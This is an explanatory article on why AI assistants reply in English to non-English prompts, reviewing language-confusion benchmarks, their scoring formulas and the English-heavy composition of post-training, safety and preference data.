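# Why AI assistants switch to English unasked, and what this shows about post-training

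## What unprompted language switching is, and the argument that blames English training

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can converse in dozens of languages, and a person who writes to one in German normally expects a reply in German. Sometimes the assistant replies in English without being asked to. This can happen when it refuses a request. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) compiled harmful requests in twelve European languages. In one of the German requests, the writer poses as a colonel of the Federal Police and demands a detailed account of a piece of fraudulent financial advice. When the researchers gave German requests of this kind to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fewer than one reply in a hundred was in German. The usual reply was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The model correctly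 declined the harmful request, but a German speaker who knows no English would not learn from this reply that it had refused.

Language switching occurs when an assistant writes some or all of a response in a language the user neither asked for nor expects. The research literature mostly calls it language confusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, uses that name and distinguishes three levels. At the level of the whole response, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct was asked in Japanese for a short text on the effects of rowing exercise and wrote an English article with an English title. At the level of the line, Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, was listing everyday uses of oil in Chinese, the user's language, and switched to German partway through the item on cooking. At the level of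 the word, Cohere's Command R put the English word "would" in the middle of a Korean sentence while explaining digital citizenship to Korean schoolchildren.

A model can switch to a language that the user hasn't used. *OLA* (2026), a study of prompts that mix Korean and English, reports replies that start correctly and then switch to Chinese or Cyrillic script mid-sentence, with the meaning intact.

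*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a paper on the internals of Alibaba's Qwen models, calls this "unexpected code-switching" and gives a formula for measuring it. The model answers N prompts whose answers should contain nothing in some language l. The code-switching ratio is the number of answers that contain any l, divided by N. An answer with one stray word of l therefore counts the same as an answer with a whole page of it. The hardest part is deciding beforehand which answers should contain no l, and the formula doesn't cover that.

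### Cases at the edge of the definition

Bilingual people often alternate between languages, which linguists call code-switching. Ace Linguist's blog post *Code-Switching for Robots* (2026) contrasts human speakers, who choose each language for a reason, with models, whose stray Korean or Arabic words in English text are unwanted artifacts. Marchisio and colleagues likewise use "confusion" only for erroneous alternation. Software has trouble telling confusion from legitimate code-switching. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) describes a filter that steers a model away from wrong-language tokens as it writes, and reports that the filter also made legitimate code-switching less common, though the model could still do it.

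Loanwords and acronyms raise a similar difficulty. A Japanese user who wants an article about AI writes the Latin letters "AI" in the middle of a Japanese sentence, and a good answer will too. Even a prompt with many such acronyms is still Japanese, because its grammar is Japanese. Replying with an English paragraph would be switching, but using an English acronym inside a Japanese sentence would not. Largely for this reason, Marchisio and colleagues exclude capitalized words from the list of English words their word-level test looks for.

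Most users don't say which language they want, but imply it by the language they write in. When a user does name a language, the assistant should use it. If somebody asks in English for an essay in Korean, the assistant is following the request when it writes in Korean and making an error if it writes in English.

A request for English may also come from an operator, Anthropic's term for a business that builds products on a model. Operators give the model standing instructions that the user may never see. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, considers a case where an operator demands formal English only and a user then writes in French. The operator may have wanted formality and not thought of French speakers, or may have wanted English whatever language the user wrote in. If the context doesn't make clear which, Anthropic suggests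 that Claude might answer formally in both languages. If the operator did mean English, an English reply is not unprompted switching, even if it seems odd to the user.

The expected language can also change during a conversation. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) translated 182 English conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and changed the language at the user's last message. When a conversation in one of these four languages ended on an English message, GPT-5 answered in English 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so about 8% of the time and otherwise kept to the earlier language. Neither habit is plainly wrong, because the right choice depends on whether the user changed language deliberately or incidentally, as Kim and colleagues point out, and a model cannot determine which with certainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's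 account of how its models should behave, offers limited guidance. It tells the assistant in voice conversations not to change the way it speaks unless the user explicitly requests it, but whether a message in a new language amounts to such a request is a matter of judgment.

An assistant that falls back on English because it cannot write Latvian has a different problem. We can distinguish the two by checking whether the same model writes the language under other conditions. Llama 3 70B, for example, can write Korean. Before Meta trained it as an assistant, it stayed in Korean on almost every Korean prompt that Marchisio and colleagues gave it, but afterwards it did so on none.

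Some English notices come from a content filter rather than a model. *Weird content management policy* (CodeKidz, 2023), a post on a Microsoft support forum, describes a German prompt on a children's programming site that triggered an English notice about the content policy of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The poster reported that the problem did not occur through OpenAI's own developer interface, which suggests that Microsoft's filter produced the notice. To the user, the notice looks much like a refusal from gpt-oss-20b, but it is a fixed string that a programmer wrote, so retraining the model would not change it.

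Models also switch into languages other than English. In a forum post, *GPT-5 ignores explicit language instructions*, a developer complains that a chatbot that searches a website with much German text answers English questions in German. In another, *Responding in different languages > UNPROMPTED!*, an English-speaking user of the code editor Cursor reports replies in German, Spanish, Swedish and Russian. These are single complaints, but *SASFT* (2025) is more systematic. It took queries whose ideal answers contain no Chinese and found Chinese in the answers of Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models, with higher rates for Thai and Arabic than for the other languages tested. All of these cases count as switching, whether or not English training has anything to do with them.

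### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a score to every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. After the words "the quick brown", five candidate tokens have these scores: "fox" 0.75, "dog" 0.20, "cube" −0.10, the Chinese word for fox −0.20, and "after" −0.30. The probability of a candidate is exp(score/T) divided by the sum of exp(score/T) over all five, where T is a setting called temperature. At T = 0.3, "fox" has a probability of 77.5% and the Chinese word 3.3%. At T = 1, the probabilities are 36.5% and 14.1%. Many systems then sample only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability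 reaches a threshold, such as 75%. At T = 0.3, "fox" reaches that threshold alone, so the Chinese word cannot be chosen. At T = 1, the set needs four tokens, including the Chinese word, and the sentence changes language about one time in six.

The confusion point is the position of the first token in the wrong language. If it comes at the start of a reply, as when a refusal opens with "I'm sorry", every later token continues an English sentence, and there is little to make the model switch back.

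The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over very large amounts of text and adjust it to predict each next token. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of replying to users. When Marchisio and colleagues gave the base version of Command R an instruction in a language other than English, it often translated the instruction instead of following it.

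Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests, pair each with the answer the model should give, and train the model to predict those answers token by token.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. For the false colonel's demand, the preferred answer in the dataset of Krasnodębska and colleagues is a German apology explaining that the speaker is an AI model. The dispreferred answer politely thanks the colonel and starts to comply. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, compared with the model before tuning. The procedure has no explicit rule about language. If the preferred answer were in English, the same step would make that English wording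 more likely, but how far the effect extended to German conversations would have to be tested.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the model write more answers like the high-scoring ones.

In these later stages, developers teach an assistant when to decline, when to contradict the user and how to qualify what it says. OpenAI wants most refusals to be a single sentence with a brief apology and a statement of inability. Its sample wordings, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that," are in English, like the document they appear in. A correction tells the user that something in the request is mistaken, and a hedge limits a claim or disclaims competence. In practice, refusals, corrections and hedges are harder to separate. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which sorts the refusals found in instruction and preference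 data, has one category for requests built on a false premise that needs correcting and another for questions about the assistant's own tastes, where the stock reply begins "As an AI". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusal wordings, includes "I don't think I can do this" and "I am just an AI", which are both refusals and hedges.

### The argument

Post-training is English-anchored when most of its examples, preference judgments and safety data are in English. The argument that blames such training for the switching has four premises:

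1. The data that developers use in post-training are mostly in English.
2. Training on such data makes a model switch to English more often than it otherwise would.
3. The switching is concentrated where post-trained behaviors come into play, such as refusals, corrections and hedges.
4. Rival causes do not explain this pattern equally well.

If all four hold, English-anchored post-training is the best available explanation of why assistants switch to English unasked. On this view, a model that learns to refuse from English examples learns the English wording together with the decision to refuse.

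The first two premises concern a cause and its effect, and either could be false while the other is true. Developers might use mostly English data without harm, if a model learns only the content of an English answer. Or English data might cause harm in an experiment, while the companies behind the large assistants use enough data in other languages to avoid it. Premise 2 also requires that a tuned model switch more than the same model did before the tuning, or more than it does when tuned on a multilingual mixture instead.

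With premise 3, the argument predicts that English appears when the user asks for something the model declines, gets a fact wrong or wants a diagnosis, while a German conversation about recipes stays German. English-heavy training could in principle cause switches in all sorts of replies, so researchers have to compare replies in those three situations with ordinary ones from the same model in the same language. They have studied refusals far more closely than corrections or hedges, so the premise is best read as three claims, of which one may turn out to be well supported while the other two remain conjecture.

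Premise 4 refers to several rival explanations. Much pretraining text is in English, so a model may tend toward English before any post-training begins. The model may also be weak in the user's language. Sampling at high temperature can produce unlikely tokens from any language, and web pages or standing instructions can introduce another language. Some of these causes would produce stray words more readily than whole English replies, which is one reason to keep the three levels separate. Switches into Chinese also test the premise, because an explanation based on English data must either attribute them to a separate cause or show that the same mechanism works for whatever language dominates a model's training.

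## How language confusion is measured, and what the scores miss

The second and third premises of the argument concern how often a model switches to English, and in which replies. The best-known test of this is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues released with their 2024 paper. A small program checks the replies, so the benchmark takes few resources to run on a new model. It measures switching in ordinary answers well, but few of its prompts, if any, would make a model refuse.

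### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The benchmark covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. Its 2,600 monolingual prompts are written in the language the answer should be in. One is a German request for an explanation of the Gini index, and another is a Spanish question about how to escape from a helicopter trapped in water. The 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are written in English but call for an answer in one of the other 14 languages, for instance by starting with "Respond in French". The monolingual prompts are closer to the case of a German speaker who gets an English refusal, because a model that answers a cross-lingual prompt in English has failed to follow an explicit instruction in an otherwise English prompt.

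Most of the prompts come from public collections. Some collections contain questions written by volunteers, some contain translations, and one contains conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Marchisio and colleagues also paid native speakers to write prompts in Japanese, Korean, Spanish and French, and added a set of complex English prompts with a median length of 159 words. One of these English prompts includes a text and instructions to extract the statistical techniques in it, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarize the text in 100 words, all in Turkish.

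The researchers then removed prompts whose answers language identification software could mislabel, since it is unreliable on short or unusual text. They dropped prompts that could be answered with a word or phrase, multiple-choice questions, and requests for lists, code, equations or HTML. When a collection included sample answers, they dropped prompts whose sample answers had fewer than five words. They also dropped questions about topics such as American presidents and brands, since a correct answer in any language would contain English names.

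Each model generates at most 100 tokens per prompt, at a temperature of 0.3. The line-level test splits the reply into lines and runs each line of more than four words through fastText, a small program that predicts a text's language. The whole reply fails if any of these lines is in the wrong language.

Replies that pass go on to the word-level test. No off-the-shelf tool could identify the language of single words, so the researchers wrote two rules. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian replies, the program looks for English dictionary words. In replies in Latin-alphabet languages, it looks for characters from outside that alphabet. The second rule catches a Chinese character in a German sentence but not an English word, because English and German share an alphabet. If a model answered a German prompt with only "I can't do that", the reply would also pass both tests,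 because it would be too short for the line-level test and would contain no foreign characters.

Suppose a model gives n replies, of which a pass the line-level test and b pass both tests. The scores are:

- Line-level pass rate: LPR = a / n
- Word-level pass rate: WPR = b / a
- Language confusion pass rate: LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

LCPR is the harmonic mean of LPR and WPR, so it stays close to the lower score. To show why it is needed, Marchisio and colleagues give the example of a model that answers one of 100 Arabic prompts in Arabic and the rest in English. Its LPR is 1%, but its WPR is 100% because the one Arabic reply contains no English words. The ordinary average would be 50.5%, while LCPR is 2 × 0.01 × 1 / 1.01, or about 2%. Llama 2 70B Instruct came close to this pattern, with an average WPR of 97.9% in languages with non-Latin scripts, although it passed the line-level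 test on 1% of Hindi prompts and no Korean ones.

### The scores of 2024

The table shows LPR, in percent, for six of the twelve models that Marchisio and colleagues tested. All of them are now old.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Cross-lingual, complex prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
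| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |

The monolingual score rose from 46% for Llama 3 to 99% for Llama 3.1, a model of the same size that the same company released in the same year. Severe confusion was therefore a fault of particular models, and developers could fix it. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the fault in Llama 2 and Llama 3 to English-centric instruction tuning, based on a comparison with base models and some fine-tuning runs of their own.

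The averages combine languages with very different scores. Llama 3 scored 98.3% in Spanish and 31% in German, and Mistral Large scored 100% in French and 19% in Hindi. Some languages also have few prompts. German has 100 monolingual prompts, so a single reply changes its score by one percentage point.

Scores fell in the cross-lingual part, most of all on the complex prompts. Length does not seem to be the reason, because the researchers found no clear pattern when they sorted the complex prompts into three groups by length. The position of the language instruction did matter. Command R passed about 86% of the time when a separate sentence at the start or end named the language, but 69% when the instruction was part of the task, as in "Generate an essay in Korean". Some cross-lingual failures may therefore be overlooked instructions, which have little to do with a habit of answering in English.

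The language detector's mistakes matter more when scores are near the top of the scale. All eight models with a monolingual average above 98% had their lowest score in Indonesian, between 92% and 97%. Software easily mistakes Indonesian for Malay, so some of the answers counted as failures may have been in Indonesian. *Language Confusion Gate* avoids the benchmark, citing the detector's errors and some prompts that call for a natural mixture of languages.

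A pass rate also counts a reply with one line in the wrong language the same as a reply that is wrong throughout. Marchisio and colleagues also report the share of all lines that are in the right language. For Llama 3 in the monolingual part, this share was 47.3%, barely above its LPR of 46.0%, which suggests that its replies were nearly always either entirely right or entirely wrong. In the cross-lingual part, 53.4% of lines were correct but the LPR was only 30.3%, so many replies must have mixed the two languages. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports separate error rates for tokens, lines and whole replies, which allows the same kind of comparison.

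### Language Confusion Entropy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a measure that reflects how much of a text is in the wrong language and how many languages it is spread over. They run software over the replies to find the language of each line or word, and write p(x) for the share in language x. They then divide the languages into an expected set, X₁, and an unexpected set, X₂. Language Confusion Entropy is

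H = − Σ (1 − p(x)) log p(x), summed over X₁, − Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over X₂.

H is 0 when every line is in the one expected language, because p(x) is then 1 and its logarithm is 0. In a ten-line answer to an Arabic prompt, nine Arabic lines and one English line give an H of 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.24, using natural logarithms. Five lines in each language give 0.69, and one Arabic line with nine English ones gives 2.17. All three answers fail the line-level test, which doesn't distinguish between them. H also rises when the errors are more varied. With eight Arabic lines, it is 0.37 if the other two are both English, but 0.51 if one is English and one is French.

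On the benchmark replies, the new measure mostly agrees with the old one at line level. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation between H and LPR of −0.72 for monolingual prompts and −0.87 for cross-lingual ones, where −1 would mean that the two rank the results in exactly opposite order. At word level, the correlation with WPR was weaker, at −0.31 and −0.47. One reason is that the entropy software checks every reply for every language, so it can count an English word in a German sentence, which WPR cannot. However, it has to infer the language of isolated words, and some, such as "Hand" and "warm", are both German and English.

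Chen and colleagues describe the measure as capturing a model's uncertainty, but they calculate it from the text the model wrote, not from its next-token probabilities. For cross-lingual prompts, they also count both the language of the instruction and the requested language as expected, so English is expected when an English prompt requests Korean. The formula treats all expected languages alike, so an answer with nine Korean lines and one English line scores 2.08, the same as an answer with one Korean line and nine English lines. The monolingual results are therefore the ones to use for studying switches to English.

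### Newer models and longer tasks

Later studies also use the benchmark, but their results are not always comparable with the 2024 scores. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) extends the testing to 18 languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) puts four worked examples before each prompt, which the original test does not. *TLPO* (2026) tests four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and scores their replies twice, once treating English as neutral, which cannot detect switches to English, and once counting any unwanted English as an error.

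*Language Confusion Gate* instead tested the leading commercial models of 2025 on translation. The models translated English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Korean and Thai. The researchers kept only sentences whose reference translation contains no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output is an error. Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of translations by Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% by GPT-5 Chat, 1.21% by Grok 4 and 5.07% by Qwen3-235B. Stray words were rare in most of these models, at least in single sentences. The test cannot detect English in a Spanish or German reply, and it does not measure how often models switch when the user hasn't named a language, since a translation request always names one.

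The most recent scores are for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) translated 699 tasks from four existing agent benchmarks into the same 23 languages, including lower-resource ones such as Khmer, Lao and Telugu. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged whether everything the agent wrote for the user during a task was in the right language. Names, codes and required English labels did not count against the agent, but one passage of its own prose in another language failed the whole task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed.

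| Model | VitaBench (food orders, travel bookings) | DeepPlanning (travel and shopping plans) | τ³-Bench (customer service) | ClawEval (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 61.8 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.1 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 98.6 | 57.5 | 92.8 | 98.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.7 | 75.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

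These numbers are not comparable with the 2024 LPRs, because a long task offers many chances to slip and a single slip fails the whole task. If an agent wrote 20 messages per task, and each had an independent 1% chance of being in the wrong language, only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its tasks would pass. Still, the scores show that 2026 models do switch languages, and that the kind of task makes a large difference. All five models also scored lower in lower-resource languages than in the high-resource group, by 3.7 to 14.8 points.

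Kuang and colleagues examined 2,000 of the failed cases from DeepPlanning and ClawEval and found that 91.2% of the switches went to English. Of the 20 DeepPlanning cases they read themselves, 13 had an English sentence before the plan, such as "Let me compile a travel plan now". In ClawEval, the English typically came just before the agent used a tool. These sentences are routine narration, not refusals or corrections. Kuang and colleagues suspect that the sentences come from the training data, but did not test this. The surrounding English may also be a source, because the tools keep their English names in every language and the travel plans keep English labels such as "Day 1:".

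*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the language of the surrounding material affects which language a model replies in. The researchers gave three models customer-service tasks in Chinese, Filipino, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. When only the conversation was in the local language, and the company's policies, database and tool descriptions stayed in English, 75% to 82% of the agents' messages were in the right language, depending on the language. When the researchers translated the other material too, the range was 92% to 98%. But the customer was also a language model, and it too sometimes used the wrong language when the other material was in English, so the agents may partly have been following the customer.

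Messages in the wrong language became more common as the conversations went on, which a single-turn benchmark cannot measure. The correlation between a message's position and the share of wrong-language messages was about 0.65 in the first version and 0.73 in the second. Nguyen and colleagues also report that most of the wrong-language messages were in English and that a minority of tasks accounted for them. The claim about English is hard to reconcile with their other figures. For every language except Filipino, English made up only a few percent of messages on average, but 18% to 25% of messages failed the language check in the first version. Mistakes by fastText on short messages might explain part of the difference.

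No language confusion scores appear to exist yet for the newest leading models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) note that multilingual testing of leading agents rarely goes beyond single knowledge questions, and that OpenAI's published safety and performance report for GPT-5.4 Thinking contains no multilingual results. Their benchmark tests agents on tasks in ten languages besides English, but it mainly measures whether the agent succeeds. The seven agents they tested scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower outside English.

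Accuracy tests can count a correct answer as false because it is in the wrong language. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, added distracting Hindi text to factual questions, and 58% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers switched to the Hindi script. A program that checked for the exact expected wording marked 71% of answers false. The researchers then read 148 of the switched answers, all to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi text, and found that 120 were still correct. That lowered the rate of false answers to 47%. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar result for systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt. When the target language was Chinese and the documents were in English, a GPT model judged that 54.7% of Llama 3 8B's answers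 had the right meaning despite the drift. The Language Confusion Benchmark has no prompts with material in a second language, and its scores miss the opposite error, since a false answer in the right language passes.

### What an average hides

Even if switches cluster in refusals, corrections and hedges, as the third premise holds, an average over ordinary prompts can be very high. Suppose that a model refuses a share r of its prompts, and that it switches to English in a share s of its refusals and a share c of its other replies. Then

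LPR = 1 − r × s − (1 − r) × c.

A model that refuses 1 prompt in 100, always in English, and never switches otherwise has an LPR of 99%. So does a model that switches to English in 1% of all its replies, whether or not they are refusals. But a German speaker whose request is refused will always get the refusal in English from the first model, and only 1 time in 100 from the second. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 have monolingual scores of 98.9% and 99.0%, which could come from either pattern.

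If anything, this calculation understates the benchmark's flaw. Hardly any model would refuse to explain how to look after chopsticks, which is one of the Chinese prompts, so r is probably well below 1% and the first model would score close to 100%. Even if a model refused one prompt in 100, a set of 100 German prompts would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing no refusals.

A high overall score can hide frequent language confusion on harmful requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues used English examples to train a model to refuse such requests, then tested it in twelve languages. It answered 99.9% of the Spanish requests in Spanish, but only 23.4% of the Slovak requests in Slovak. If 1 in 100 of a Slovak speaker's requests were harmful and the model made no other language errors, its LPR in Slovak would still be 1 − 0.01 × 0.766, or 99.2%.

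The scores are likely to miss corrections and hedges for other reasons. The researchers removed prompts that a word or phrase could answer, and questions with a false premise often have answers that short, such as the correct city or year. Disclaimers often come at the end of a reply, where the 100-token limit can cut them off. The limit also allows less text in some languages than in others. In Kuang and colleagues' tests, the same instructions took 1.23 to 1.53 times as many tokens in a group of languages that includes Hindi, Korean and Turkish as in English. Marchisio and colleagues acknowledge that models that write short replies also have an advantage, because they have fewer chances to make a mistake.

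More prompts of the same kind would make the average more precise but wouldn't change any of this. To test the third premise, researchers have to deliberately provoke refusals, corrections and hedges.

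## How much of the training data for assistants is in English

The argument's first premise is that most post-training data is in English. This is true of open datasets by a wide margin, as anyone can check. Companies disclose much less about the data behind their assistants, although Meta published a breakdown for one generation of its Llama models. Instruction, preference and safety data need separate counts, because a model could learn to converse from examples in many languages and still learn to refuse almost entirely from English ones.

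### Open instruction data

*Fixing It in Post* (2025) analyzes two large open collections for instruction tuning, Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolTalk from Hugging Face. English accounts for 95.4% of Tulu's roughly 912,000 examples, followed by Russian with 1.5% and Chinese with 1.1%. English accounts for 99.3% of SmolTalk's examples, which number about a million. The remaining 0.7% includes many calculations that contain no words but that the language-detection software assigned to another language.

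The figure for Tulu may be somewhat too high. Tulu takes 10.0% of its examples from Aya, a multilingual collection, so if all of these were in other languages, English could make up at most 90%. Either many of the Aya examples are in English or the software mislabeled some examples as English.

*Pragyaan* (2025), a project that builds training data for Indian languages, describes large post-training datasets as predominantly English-centric. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training in general the same way.

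### Meta's instruction and preference data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the percentage of examples of each kind in the data behind Llama 3.1.

| Kind of data | Instruction tuning | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66 | 81.99 |
| Reasoning and tool use | 21.19 | 5.89 |
| Code | 14.89 | 6.93 |
| Exam-like questions | 8.14 | – |
| Multilingual | 3.01 | 5.19 |
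| Long documents | 0.11 | – |

The table doesn't give the language of the code, reasoning and exam examples, so English makes up at least 53% of the instruction data, and about 97% if all of those examples are in English. For the preference data, which Meta's annotators produced by conversing with models and comparing two answers at each turn, the range is 82% to 95%. The ratio of general English to multilingual examples is similar in both datasets, at 17.5 to 1 in the instruction data and 15.8 to 1 in the preference data.

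Much of the multilingual instruction data is little like a conversation with a user. Meta took 44.2% of it from other language-processing tasks, such as exam questions rewritten as dialogues, and another 34.6% consists of translated reasoning problems. Human annotators wrote only 2.4%, and the remaining 18.8% consists of a model's answers to the annotators' prompts. These last two groups together make up about 0.6% of all the instruction examples. The multilingual conversations were also shorter, averaging 2.7 turns against 6.3 in general English, so the data contained fewer examples of staying in another language over a long exchange.

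Even so, Llama 3.1 70B stayed in the user's language on 99% of the monolingual prompts in the Language Confusion Benchmark. Training on a mostly English mixture evidently doesn't force a model to answer ordinary questions in English, and a few percent of multilingual examples may be enough to prevent it. Whether those examples also teach a model to refuse in German depends on how many of them are German refusals.

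Counts for open preference data are harder to find. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper from Cohere, describes the datasets for both instruction and preference training as almost entirely focused on English.

### Safety data

Safety data can be either instruction data or preference data. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, is the broadest count and covers 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 were only in English, 10 only in Chinese, and one each only in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. One of these covers 106 languages, but only by machine translation from English.

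These numbers are weaker evidence about training than they seem, because researchers made 112 of the 144 datasets purely for testing models and only 6 specifically to train them on examples of good behavior. The review also counts datasets rather than examples, so a set of 40 prompts has the same weight as one with millions.

Three safety collections supply about 111,000 of Tulu's training examples, or 12.2%. They are separate from Aya, and the Russian and Chinese examples in Tulu are mostly requests for information. Tulu therefore contains many refusals and many languages, but probably few refusals in a language other than English.

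Safety research is similarly skewed toward English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops and discarded 28% as irrelevant. Of the relevant papers, 6 of 7 covered only English in 2020, and 118 of 153 did in 2024. The paper describes a growing gap. The difference in numbers did grow, but the English-only share was 76% in 2023 and 77% in 2024, so work on other languages grew about as fast. The imbalance was greatest in papers on alignment and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Half of the English-only papers don't state which language they studied.

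Yong and colleagues also looked at top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. Of the 24 whose developers had published a report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some of the other developers may have done such work without describing it.

Meta found that safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages, and concluded that it had to collect safety data for each one. But the instruction-tuning percentages in the table cover only what Meta calls its "helpfulness" data, so they don't show how much of the safety data was in English.

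### Why English dominates

Much of the data is in English partly because of who writes it. About half of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. The five universities and nonprofit institutes with the most datasets are all American, as are four of the top five companies. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted words that have distinct American and British forms in 21 public post-training datasets. The American form appeared in 76% of cases in the supervised fine-tuning data and in 87% in the safety-preference data. These percentages don't measure how much of the data is in English, and they could reflect the habits of models that wrote some of the data as well as those of American annotators.

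Developers also build new datasets from old ones. Of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from earlier ones. Language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5, wrote every prompt or question in 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023. Meta states that models generated most of its training data. If the original data is in English, the data built from it can also be in English without anyone deciding again to put English first.

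Judgments by native speakers are expensive, which Peppin and colleagues give as a reason to supplement human annotation with synthetic and translated material in evaluation. Preference data are also hard to collect because annotators compare answers that models have written, so they can't produce useful comparisons in Thai until a model writes decent Thai. To get around this, Meta took a copy of Llama during pretraining and trained it further on text that was 90% multilingual. Meta's annotators worked with this copy until the main model was ready.

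Machine translation seems an inexpensive way to add training data in other languages, since a developer could translate an English request along with its better and worse answers. *Pragyaan* lists translation as one of three usual ways to extend post-training data, along with templates and writing examples by hand. Translation is also common in multilingual safety testing. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, found that many relied on machine translation alone to create their test prompts.

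Peppin and colleagues point out that when safety data are translated, a harmful prompt can lose its harmful meaning or stop making sense. If a developer then pairs the translated prompt with a refusal, the model learns to decline a harmless request. Translated answers can also sound unnatural, and the topics are still those of English-speaking countries. Meta avoided machine translation for these reasons, except for mathematical problems, whose simple wording translated well.

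Cohere used translation more freely. For Aya 101, it had another model write varied refusals to known harmful prompts, then machine-translated the dataset into all 101 languages the model covers. For later preference data, it translated English prompts into 22 languages and used several models to generate answers for each language. Both projects show that a developer can produce post-training data in many languages without hiring annotators for each, though quality may suffer.

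### Reward models in other languages

Developers can collect fewer human judgments if they train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Its accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested a range of reward models in 23 languages and found that they performed significantly worse outside English. They did better in languages with more available text. They also did better when the test material was better translated, so bad translations may account for some of the gap. *mR3* (2025) reported that existing reward models still performed worse outside English, and that there was still very little research on multilingual ones.

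*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports how accurately a reward derived from a model preference-tuned in English judges answers in different languages. Roughly speaking, an answer scores highly if the tuning made the model more likely to write it. The accuracy was 71% in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish, compared with 50% for guessing. Translating the answers into English before scoring them gave unreliable results, and a reward model trained on real multilingual conversations was less accurate on average than the English-based reward.

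These errors affect the training data because reward models help select it. For each prompt from its annotators, Meta typically had a model write 10 to 30 answers and kept the one its reward model scored highest. If the reward model scores Spanish answers inaccurately, the Spanish examples it selects will be worse than the English ones, which gives a developer a reason to rely on English.

A reward model could also cause switching directly, by scoring a fluent English answer to a Spanish question higher than a clumsy Spanish one. The accuracy figures don't measure this, because both answers in a test pair are normally in the same language. Before using its reward model to select answers, Meta checked whether each answer was in the same language as its prompt, and whether Hindi typed in Latin letters got an answer in the same script.

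### What outsiders can learn about undisclosed data

One objection is that Tulu and SmolTalk are weak evidence about how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini were trained. Companies with customers worldwide have the money and the motive to collect more balanced data than academics do. A balanced mixture is possible. *In2x at WMT25 Translation Task* (2025) describes a Japanese-focused model trained on 2 million post-training examples, which aimed for equal amounts of Japanese, Chinese and English.

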